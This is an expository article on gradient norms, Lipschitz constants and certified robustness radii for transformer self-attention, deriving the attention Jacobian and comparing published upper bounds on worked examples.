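# Gradient Norms and Local Lipschitz Constants as Measures of Adversarial Sensitivity in Transformer Attention

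## What gradient norms and Lipschitz constants measure

Gradient norms and Lipschitz constants measure how strongly a function's output responds to a small change in its input. In research on adversarial robustness, the function is a trained neural network, and an attacker chooses the change to make the network err. An altered input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually test for such weaknesses by running an attack and counting how often it succeeds, but a better attack might succeed more often. Gradient norms and Lipschitz constants are properties of the network and do not depend on the choice of attack. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models, it is still unclear how far a low value makes the model hard to fool.

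### Transformers and attacks on them

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are fragments of words in a text or small square patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a self-attention layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. A softmax exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the token's attention row, and the layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors. A small change to the input therefore changes both the weights and the value vectors.

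The network outputs logits, one raw score per class (in a language model, one per possible next token), and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a softmax over the logits gives to the correct class.

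An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is the vector that the attacker adds to the input $x$. The attack budget $\epsilon$ caps its size in some p-norm, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is Euclidean length when $p=2$ and the largest change to any single value when $p=\infty$. On images with values between 0 and 1, a common budget is $8/255$ in the max norm, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses this budget as its robustness threshold.

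The standard attack within such a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each input they examined and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They argued from this that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies only on first derivatives. This argument is empirical and doesn't cover attacks that use no derivatives. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, partly fills that gap.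 It combines two versions of PGD that need no hand-tuning, an attack named FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that only queries the model's scores. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail.

A failed attack does not prove that the next one will fail. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet et al., 2026) describes robust accuracy under an attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the share of inputs with a proof of robustness as a lower bound. Gradient norms are part of the first-order reasoning behind PGD. Lipschitz constants provide the lower bound if they are proven.

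### Gradients, Jacobians and three kinds of Lipschitz constant

The model maps an input $x$ to a vector of logits $f(x)$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value, and for a small perturbation $\delta$, $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\delta$. The spectral norm of $J(x)$, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which $J(x)$ can stretch a perturbation in Euclidean length. For a scalar output, the Jacobian has a single row, the gradient, whose Euclidean length is the input gradient norm.

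Papers report gradient norms of different scalars, and these norms are not interchangeable. By the chain rule, the gradient of a scalar $s$ that depends on the logits is $J^\top$ times the derivative of $s$ with respect to the logits, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. If $s$ is the difference of two logits, this derivative has length $\sqrt2$, so the gradient norm is at most $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm of $J$. If $s$ is the cross-entropy loss, the derivative is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, which shrinks to zero as the model grows confident of the right answer. The loss gradient can therefore be small just because the model is confident, even when the Jacobian is large.

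A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ on a set if $\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le L\|u-v\|$ for all $u,v$ in the set. The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$ over all possible inputs. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$ over a ball of radius $R$ around one input $x$. The pointwise constant is the norm of the Jacobian at that input, $\|J(x)\|$.

For a differentiable scalar function on a convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from this fact. Along a straight line from $u$ to $v$, each small step changes the output by at most the gradient norm there times the length of the step. The same holds for vector outputs with the norm of the Jacobian. The pointwise constant is therefore never above the local one, the local one is never above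 the global one, and the local constant approaches the pointwise constant as the ball shrinks. The paper uses one-sided derivatives to extend the argument to networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero and so have kinks.

Many papers use "local Lipschitz constant" for $\|J(x)\|$ at a single point, which is easy to confuse with the maximum of $\|J\|$ over a ball around $x$. One backward pass gives the gradient of a scalar at a point, whereas finding the maximum over the ball is a hard optimisation problem, and sampling gradients inside the ball gives only a lower bound. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so practitioners usually use an upper bound such as the product of the layers' constants.

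### The first-order rule

Suppose the attacker may choose any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$. For small $\epsilon$ the loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$. Hölder's inequality bounds this product by $\|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some $\delta$ always attains the bound. The largest change is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} |L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_q .$$

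The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. With a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation points along $g$, and the dual norm is also Euclidean. With a max-norm budget, the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. For $g=(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss rises by about 0.05 in the Euclidean case and 0.07 in the max-norm case. A paper that reports Euclidean gradient norms but tests with max-norm attacks therefore uses a related but incorrect measure of sensitivity to those attacks.

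Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this rule to explain why image classifiers were so fragile. If a neuron receives $d$ input values, the usual initialisation gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the output at a stable size. Random noise of size $\epsilon$ per value mostly cancels, and the output moves by about $\epsilon$. An attacker who matches the sign of every weight gets $d$ contributions of $\epsilon/\sqrt d$, which add up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$. They proved that the same growth holds for deep networks of linear and convolutional layers with ReLU units at their random initial weights. They then enlarged the 32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 dataset to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradient norm still grew with $\sqrt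 d$ in the trained networks, though strong adversarial training on PGD examples flattened the trend. In a separate set of networks, average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly.

That result is now mostly of historical interest. The theorems do not cover residual connections, which every standard transformer has, and the near-perfect prediction held at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of $8/255$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of the dimension effect, which shrinks real high-resolution photographs instead of enlarging small ones. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies $d$ by 39, so a square-root law would cut the mean squared distortion an attack needs by about the same factor, other things being equal. For an undefended ResNet-50, a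 standard convolutional network, the mean squared distortion needed for 90% attack success falls by a factor of about 8 on food photographs and about 130 on identifying which AI generator made an image. The distortion falls with increasing resolution, as predicted, but the exponent differs between the two tasks. The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

### From margin to certified radius

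The first-order rule is an approximation at one point. To prove that no perturbation within some distance can change a prediction, one needs a bound on the slope everywhere the perturbation might go. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the argument in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $j$ a rival, and $h_j(x) = f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ the difference of their logits. Suppose $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant for $h_j$ on the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. A perturbation of length $r\le R$ can lower $h_j$ by at most $L_j r$, so the rival cannot overtake while $r < h_j(x)/L_j$. Taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius

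$$\min\Big\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{h_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\Big\}.$$

For a correctly classified input, if the same constant $L$ applies to all rival classes, the radius is the margin divided by $L$, capped at $R$ because $L$ bounds the slope only inside the ball. For a linear classifier the radius is exact, since the slope is the same everywhere.

A small example shows why the gradient at the input cannot replace $L$. Let the logit difference along some direction be $2 - 50t^2$, where $t$ is the distance from the input. The slope is zero at $t=0$, so dividing the logit difference by the pointwise constant would give an infinite radius, yet the prediction flips at $t=0.2$. Over a ball of radius $R$ the steepest slope is $100R$, and the best choice of $R$ gives a certified radius of about 0.14, which is safe but smaller than the true distance. A global constant would give an even smaller radius. As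 Hein and Andriushchenko point out, a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and a global constant reflects only the transitions. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

Some papers write the radius as the margin over $\sqrt2 L$ because their $L$ bounds the change of the whole logit vector in Euclidean length, and a difference of two logits can change $\sqrt2$ times as fast. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the version for general p-norms, where the factor is $2^{1-1/p}$. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at $x$ can still have a large certified radius there.

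With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 for the logit difference, the certified Euclidean radius is 0.2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one by $8/255$ gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 8/255 \approx 12$, about 60 times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.2 spread evenly over the image would shift each value by only about an eighth of a brightness step. At the same margin, certifying a Euclidean ball large enough to cover the full $8/255$ budget would require a constant of about 0.16. The certificate does not establish whether the model is vulnerable to perturbations of length between 0.2 and 12.

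### Why the constant means little without the margin

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every logit ten times as large. The Lipschitz constant of every logit difference rises from 10 to 100 and the margin rises from 2 to 20, so the certified radius stays at 0.2. The ranking of the logits is the same at every input, so every prediction is unchanged and every adversarial example still works at the same distance. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant to make a model's confidence more accurate. Chiron and colleagues point out that it cannot make the model more robust, for the same reason.

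Comparing two models by their Lipschitz constants alone, or by their margins alone, is close to meaningless unless something fixes the scale of their logits. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the surroundings of one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

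Scaling up the logits can shrink the loss gradient even as it raises the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a two-class model has margin 2 and the gradient of its logit difference has norm 10 at the input. The norm of the loss gradient is this norm times the probability of the wrong class, $0.12\times 10$, or about 1.2. If the logits grow tenfold, the probability of the wrong class falls to about two in a billion, and the norm of the loss gradient drops to about $2\times10^{-7}$. The Lipschitz constant has risen by a factor of ten and the loss gradient has fallen by a factor of more than five million, although the predicted classes have not changed. A PGD step that uses only the signs of the gradient would still have the same direction, as long as the gradient does not round to zero. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are too small or too uninformative to guide an attack even though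 adversarial examples exist.

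## How one attention layer responds to a small input change

The Jacobian of a single attention head has an exact formula with three terms, each corresponding to one way a changed token can alter the output.

### The three parts of the Jacobian

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the token vectors. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is $s_{ij}=x_i^\top A x_j$, where the matrix $A$ combines the query matrix, the key matrix and a fixed scaling factor. The softmax over $j$ turns these scores into the attention weights $p_{i1},\dots,p_{iN}$. The head's output for token $i$ is $y_i = W\mu_i$, where $W$ is the value matrix and $\mu_i=\sum_j p_{ij}x_j$ is the weighted average of the token vectors.

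Now move every token $x_j$ by a small vector $\varepsilon_j$. The average changes because the tokens move and because the weights move. To first order, the scores change by

$$\delta s_{ij} = \varepsilon_i^\top A x_j + x_i^\top A\,\varepsilon_j .$$

The first term comes from token $i$'s query and the second from token $j$'s key. Differentiating the softmax gives the change in the weights,

$$\delta p_{ij} = p_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_k p_{ik}\,\delta s_{ik}\Big).$$

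A weight grows only if its score rises by more than the row's average, and it grows in proportion to its current size. Putting this into $y_i$ and collecting everything that multiplies the change in one token $m$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_m} = \underbrace{p_{im}W}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{p_{im}W(x_m-\mu_i)(A^\top x_i)^\top}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{\mathbf 1_{m=i}\,W C_i A^\top}_{\text{query}},$$

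$$C_i=\sum_j p_{ij}(x_j-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_i)^\top .$$

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) derives this Jacobian in closed form. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) splits it into the three parts above. A causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones in a language model, shortens each row but does not change the formula.

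The value part is what remains when the attention weights are held fixed. It multiplies the change in token $m$ by $p_{im}W$. Since the attention weight $p_{im}$ is at most 1, the norm of the value part is at most the norm of $W$.

The key part describes how token $i$'s attention weight on token $m$ changes when token $m$'s key changes. This moves the average towards $x_m$ or away from it, unless $x_m$ already equals the average. Only the component of $\varepsilon_m$ along $A^\top x_i$ matters, because the rest of $\varepsilon_m$ does not change token $m$'s score with token $i$.

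The query part appears only when the changed token is token $i$. A new query shifts all the scores in the row. With the attention weights fixed, the key and query parts grow with the square of the tokens' size because each contains products of two token vectors, while the value part doesn't depend on token size.

### The query part is a covariance

The matrix $C_i$ is the covariance of the tokens under the probabilities in the attention row. If most of the weight is on similar tokens, the covariance is near zero and a small change in the query barely changes the output, but if the weight is spread over very different tokens, a small change in the query can change the output a lot.

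*Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) writes the same term with separate query, key and value matrices, which makes it a cross-covariance between keys and values. A small change in the query therefore affects the output only if keys and values vary together. If two groups of tokens have different keys but identical values, moving attention weight from one group to the other doesn't change the output.

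The covariance also limits how many independent directions of query change have a first-order effect. Do and Thai prove that the rank of the query part is at most the dimension of the space that the attended tokens span around their average. If those tokens all lie on one line, only one direction of query change has a first-order effect, however many dimensions the model has. *Echo* (2026) gives a related limit for the derivative with respect to the query vector, whose rank is at most the smallest of the query dimension, the value dimension and the number of tokens minus one.

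When all $N$ tokens are identical, the key and query parts both vanish. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that if $W$ is also the identity, the spectral norm of the whole layer's Jacobian is exactly 1 at any sequence length.

The three parts are added as matrices, so their effects on a perturbation can reinforce or cancel each other. Do and Thai look for perturbations that shrink when the attention weights stay frozen but grow when the weights can respond. They give an exact eigenvalue test for whether such a direction exists within the space that frozen attention shrinks. The query and key parts can reverse the shrinking together even when each is too weak to do so alone. In experiments on four transformer architectures, they found such directions, and random search often missed the ones that frozen attention shrinks most. They perturbed hidden representations,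 not model inputs, so this isn't a result about attacks. The experiments do suggest that one can badly underestimate a head's sensitivity by freezing its attention map or by sampling a few random directions.

### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The formula leads quickly to the main theorem of Kim and colleagues: standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any p-norm. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, $W=1$ and $A=a\neq0$. The derivative of an output with respect to its own token is then

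$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = p_{ii} + a\,p_{ii}(x_i-\mu_i)x_i + a\,\mathrm{Var}_i(x),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i(x)$ is the variance of the tokens under row $i$. Set $x_i=0$. Every score in the row is now zero whatever the other tokens are, so the row is uniform, the middle term disappears, and the derivative equals $1/N + a\,\mathrm{Var}_i(x)$. The other tokens can be as far apart as one likes, so the variance has no upper limit and neither does the derivative. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore infinite.

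With vector tokens, the variance becomes the covariance matrix $C_i$, and setting $x_i=0$ again makes its entries unbounded. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't generally prevent this, because one can choose $x_i$ so that its query, including the bias, is zero. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant that scores tokens by distance and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Three tokens are enough to see the effect. Take the values $0$, $R$ and $-R$ with $a=1$. The first token's row is uniform, its output is 0, and the variance is $2R^2/3$, so the derivative is $1/3+2R^2/3$. At $R=10$ this is 67. With frozen weights it would be only $1/3$, so this is also an extreme case of the reversal that Do and Thai describe. Moving the first token away from 0 while the other two stay at 10 and −10 gives these values:

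| First token | Its output | Derivative with respect to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 9.92 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 9.999 | 0.009 |

When the token reaches 1, almost all of the weight in its row is on the token at 10. The output can hardly move any further, because an average always stays within the range of the numbers it averages. The derivative has fallen by a factor of more than 7,000.

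The pointwise constant is a poor estimate of how much a step of size 1 changes the output here. Moving between 0 and 1 in either direction changes the output by 10, but extrapolating from the slope gives a change of 67 at 0 and about 0.009 at 1. The local Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius 1 is at least 67 at both points, because both balls include 0, where the slope is 67. A gradient-based attack starting from 1 would get almost no signal about this token.

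The theorem covers unbounded inputs, but the inputs to attention in a working transformer are bounded. Castin and colleagues point out that normalisation layers rescale the tokens before they enter attention (or, in older designs, at the end of the preceding layer), so their size depends only on learned parameters. The Lipschitz constant is finite on such a bounded set, but it can still be large. Even when normalisation gives every token the same nonzero length, a token's query can be zero. In BERT, an early language model, each head's query matrix maps 768 dimensions to 64, so many nonzero tokens have a zero query and hence a uniform row of attention weights.

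Large tokens alone do not make the derivative grow without bound either. Castin and colleagues prove that for almost every input, multiplying all the tokens by a growing factor makes each row of attention weights converge to a single weight of 1. The convergence is exponentially fast, while the products of tokens grow only quadratically, so the key and query parts of the derivative vanish and only the value part remains. Kim and colleagues' construction avoids this by holding one token at exactly zero, which keeps that token's scores tied. Attention in trained models falls somewhere between these cases. Castin and colleagues call the single-weight limit oversimplified because real rows tend to be sparse but have more than one nonzero weight.

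### The softmax Jacobian

Much of the preceding behaviour depends on how the weights respond to the scores. For a row $p$, the change in the weights is $\delta p = S\,\delta s$, with the softmax Jacobian

$$S = \mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The covariance in the query part is $C_i = X^\top S X$, where the rows of $X$ are the tokens and $S$ is the softmax Jacobian.

Luo and colleagues note that, for any vector $v$, $v^\top S v$ is the variance of $v$'s entries weighted by the attention row. The spectral norm of $S$ is therefore the largest variance that the entries of a unit vector can have. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the norm is at most $1/2$. The norm equals $1/2$ when the row splits its weight equally between two tokens.

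*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is $1/2$ in every p-norm. The absolute values in row $i$ of $S$ sum to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $1/2$. This proves the bound for the 1-norm and the max norm, and an interpolation inequality extends it to the norms between them. For the 1-norm and the max norm, any attention row that gives some token a weight of exactly $1/2$ attains the constant. For the norms in between, an attention row with more than two tokens can only approach it, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported $1/4$.

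To check the bound, Nair took attention scores from trained models, added small random perturbations and recorded the largest ratio of weight change to score change. On prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the ratio reached 0.4995 in Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) and 0.4999 in GPT-2. The bound therefore could not be lowered much even if it only had to cover scores produced by real text. But these ratios are maxima over a very large number of rows, so they don't show how often a row comes close to the worst case.

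Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a bound that depends on the row. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights, then

$$p_{(2)} \le \|S\|_2 \le g_1 = p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big).$$

The older bound $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$ follows from $g_1$ because $p_{(2)}$ is at most $1-p_{(1)}$. For a uniform row, $g_1$ equals the exact norm, $1/N$, and the older bound is nearly twice as large. On attention rows from ViT-L, a large image transformer, the mean relative error was 0.035 for $g_1$, 0.85 for the older bound, and 20.19 for using the largest weight.

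The bound $g_1$ is small when one token has nearly all the weight and also when no token has much. For the second case, *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) shows that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most $e^{\Delta}/N$ if the scores in a row of $N$ tokens differ by at most $\Delta$. With 196 image patches and $\Delta = 1$, this bound is about 0.014.

### How the choice of norm changes the ranking

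By the spectral norm, a uniform row over many tokens is among the least sensitive that a head can have. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, reaches the opposite verdict with the infinity-to-1 norm. It measures the largest possible sum of absolute weight changes, to first order, per unit of the largest change in any one score. Emadi proves that it equals

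$$\theta(p) = 4\max_{T}\; p(T)\big(1-p(T)\big),$$

where $T$ ranges over all sets of tokens and $p(T)$ is the total weight of the set. The sum of absolute changes is a convex function of the score changes, so it is largest at a corner of the allowed cube, where every score moves by exactly $+1$ or $-1$. If $T$ is the set whose scores go up, the weights in $T$ rise by $2p(T)(1-p(T))$ in total and the others fall by the same amount. The norm is 1 whenever one can divide the tokens into two groups of equal weight. A uniform row allows this if $N$ is even, and for odd $N$ the value is $1-1/N^2$. An uneven row can reach 1 too. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 do, since one 0.4 and one 0.1 make a half.

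This norm is at most 1 for every row, so it also limits the effect of large score changes. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) proves that the absolute weight changes add up to no more than the largest score change, whatever its size.

The two norms rank attention rows differently. For rows over 100 tokens they give:

| Attention row | Spectral norm | Infinity-to-1 norm |
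|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.01 each | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
| All weight on one token (a limit) | 0 | 0 |

The spectral norm is nine times as large for the row with a dominant token as for the uniform row, while the infinity-to-1 norm is almost two thirds smaller. Flattening the row would therefore make this head less sensitive as measured by the spectral norm, but more sensitive as measured by the infinity-to-1 norm.

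Both norms are correct, but they differ in what counts as a small perturbation. If half of the scores in the uniform row rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, each weight changes by 0.001. The Euclidean length of the change is 1 for the scores and 0.01 for the weights, a ratio of 0.01. The largest score change and the total weight change are both 0.1, a ratio of 1. The spectral norm describes an attacker whose total change to the scores is limited in Euclidean length, and who gains little when each token has only a hundredth of the weight. The infinity-to-1 norm applies when the attacker can change every score by the full amount at the same time.

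What the attacker can change determines which of these is closer to a real attack. A max-norm attack on an image alters every patch, so it can shift all the keys and therefore all the scores in a row, much as in the infinity-to-1 norm. Replacing one word in a text directly changes one key at the first layer, and so only one score in each other token's row. On a uniform row, the weight changes add up to about $2/N$ times the score change. In later layers, the replaced word has already influenced other tokens, so the two attacks differ less. The attacker can't set the scores freely in either case. For example, with 64-dimensional queries and a thousand tokens, changing a query can produce at most 64 independent patterns of score change, and the worst pattern for the softmax may not be a combination of them.

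Emadi also estimated $\theta$ while training GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters and found values close to 1 throughout. These results do not support Emadi's conclusion that attention never sharpens to reduce its sensitivity. The layer-by-layer results are 95th percentiles at three of the 36 layers, so they show only that at least one row in twenty is near the maximum. The training runs were also short, at about 330 million tokens. The ViT-L measurements of Yudin and colleagues suggest that $\theta$ is low in at least some rows, because the largest weight can exceed the true norm by a relative error of 20 only in a row where that weight is above 0.95, which puts $\theta$ below 0.2.

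Neither norm of $S$ determines how sensitive the attention output is, because neither takes the token values into account. In the three-token example at 0, the spectral norm of $S$ is only $1/3$, but the variance is quadratic in the tokens, whose squares sum to 200, so it is about 67. The variance can stay large as the number of tokens grows. If half of $N$ tokens are at $R$ and half at $-R$, a uniform row has spectral norm $1/N$ but variance $R^2$. The infinity-to-1 norm, which is 1 here, is a better indicator of sensitivity. It overstates the sensitivity for a uniform row over identical tokens, because shifting weight among them does not change the output.

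When an attention row is one-hot, both norms are zero, but the value part of the derivative remains. In the three-token example with the first token at 1, the derivative of that token's output is 0.009 with respect to its own input and 1.001 with respect to the token at 10. The head copies the token at 10, so it passes on a small perturbation of that token almost unchanged.

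## Upper bounds for attention and how loose they are

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so any upper bound can hold only for a restricted set of inputs. Published bounds restrict the inputs in different ways, and for the same layer and input they can differ by a factor of millions.

The matrix $X$ has the $N$ tokens as rows, and $P$ is the attention map, the $N\times N$ matrix of attention rows. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are one head's query, key and value matrices, and $A = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the head's dimension. Plain bars denote the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of all the tokens' entries taken together. The first three bounds use this norm to measure changes to the input and output.

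### Three bounds for one head

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, treat attention as a product of three linear maps, which produce the queries, keys and values. For inputs within a distance $\delta$ of $X$, they give the bound

$$N(N+1)\,(\|X\|_F+\delta)^2\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|+1\big).$$

If token norms stay fixed as the sequence length $N$ grows, $\|X\|_F^2$ is proportional to $N$ and the bound grows as $N^3$. As printed, the bound can't hold for very small inputs. At $X=0$ the layer averages the value vectors and has a Lipschitz constant of $\|W_V\|$, but the formula goes to zero as $\delta$ does. Tokens in a working transformer are rarely that small, so this error matters less than the size of the bound. Hu and colleagues use the formula to justify penalising the weight norms in training. Yudin and colleagues object that the bound is too far above the true constant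 to explain any gain in robustness.

Castin and colleagues assume only that each token has length at most $R$. Their bound for all such inputs is

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4N+1)+N\big)^{1/2},$$

which grows as $\sqrt N$. With a causal mask, $4N+1$ becomes $N+1$. The condition on $R$ is easy to misread. Luo and colleagues restate the bound for a ball around the whole input, and for 197 tokens of length 1 the whole input has length 14. Putting 14 in place of 1 raises the result from 54 to about 9,600 when the weight norms are 1.

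The bound of Yudin and colleagues depends on the attention map at the given input:

$$\|J(X)\| \le \|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|S_i\|\Big),$$

where $S_i$ is the softmax Jacobian of row $i$. The term $\|P\|$ comes from the value part of the attention Jacobian, and the key and query parts contribute one $\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|S_i\|$ each. This is a bound on the pointwise constant, so covering a ball around $X$ requires its maximum over the ball.

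### Why length matters, and when it does not

If every token attends only to token 1, moving token 1 by $\varepsilon$ moves all $N$ outputs by the same vector. The joint Euclidean length of these $N$ equal changes is $\sqrt N$ times the length of one. Any upper bound in this norm must therefore include the factor $\sqrt N$ as long as such an attention map is possible.

Castin and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for the case where the value matrix is the identity. They put one token at a point on an eigenvector of $A$ and the other $N-1$ together at another point on the same line, so that each of the $N-1$ scores the lone token higher than the rest by $2R^2\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the larger of two numbers: minus the smallest real eigenvalue of $A$, and an eighth of the largest. The lone token's weight in each of those rows is $1/(1+(N-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma})$. Moving it moves $N-1$ outputs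 in proportion to this weight, so the Lipschitz constant is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+(N-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}} .$$

If $N\le 1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the lone token's weight is at least one half and the constant is at least $\sqrt{N-1}/2$. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, $R^2\gamma$ is between about 100 and 1,000, so every realistic sequence length satisfies this condition. The weight is then almost exactly 1, and the lower bound is almost exactly $\sqrt{N-1}$.

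The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on length but not on token size. For large $\|A\|R^2$, the upper bound is about $2\sqrt3\,\|A\|R^2\sqrt N$, which is roughly $3.5\,\|A\|R^2$ times the lower bound at realistic lengths. With $R^2\gamma=100$, the two differ by a factor of at least 346, because $\|A\|$ is never smaller than $\gamma$. A second construction closes most of this gap, but only when $N$ is close to $e^{2R^2\gamma}$, or about $10^{87}$ tokens in this example.

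For extremely long sequences Castin and colleagues use what they call the mean-field regime, where the tokens are a cloud of probability mass instead of a list. The size of a change is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one has to move the mass to turn one cloud into the other. Building on earlier calculations by other researchers, they obtain

$$\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2},$$

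which has no $N$ in it and also holds for ordinary finite sequences. The price is the exponential. At $\|A\|R^2=1$ the bound is about 30 times $\|W_V\|$, but at 100 it is about $2\times10^{89}$ times $\|W_V\|$.

Their third result covers large tokens at a fixed length. For almost every input, each attention row concentrates on a single token as the tokens grow. Once this happens, the pointwise constant is at most about $\|W_V\|\sqrt N$, however large the tokens become. The size required depends on the input, because nearly tied scores need larger tokens to separate them. The result therefore doesn't bound the constant over a whole ball, which also contains inputs with tied scores, like the earlier three-token example.

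### The bounds on the same input

An image transformer that cuts a picture into 196 patches and adds one classification token has $N=197$ tokens. Suppose all the weight norms, including $\|A\|$, are 1 and the tokens have length at most 1. The bound of Hu and colleagues at a single point is then $197\times198\times197\times2$, or about 15.4 million, while the bound of Castin and colleagues is $\sqrt3\times\sqrt{789+197}\approx54$.

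In the bound of Yudin and colleagues, $\|P\|$ is at most $\sqrt{197}\approx14$, $\|X\|^2$ is at most 197 and $\|S_i\|$ is at most $1/2$, so the bound is at most $14+197=211$. If attention is uniform, $\|P\|$ is 1 and $\|S_i\|$ is $1/197$, so the bound is at most $1+2=3$. The table repeats the calculation for tokens of length up to 10.

| Bound | Tokens up to 1 | Tokens up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15.4 million | 1.5 billion |
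| Castin and colleagues, general | 54 | 4,865 |
| Castin and colleagues, length-free | 30 | $2\times10^{89}$ |
| Yudin and colleagues, every factor at its maximum | 211 | 19,714 |
| Yudin and colleagues, uniform attention | 3 | 201 |

The values 54 and 211 assume $\|A\| = 1$. If the query and key norms are 1 instead and $k=64$, $\|A\|$ is at most $1/8$ because $A$ includes the factor $1/\sqrt k$, and the values fall to 25 and 39.

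No input in the first column can reach 211. Scores between unit-length tokens lie between −1 and 1 here, so no attention weight can exceed 0.037 and $\|S_i\|$ is far below $1/2$. Within this range of scores, the bound is at most 17.5. The 211 comes from maximising each factor separately, but the factors cannot all reach their maximum together.

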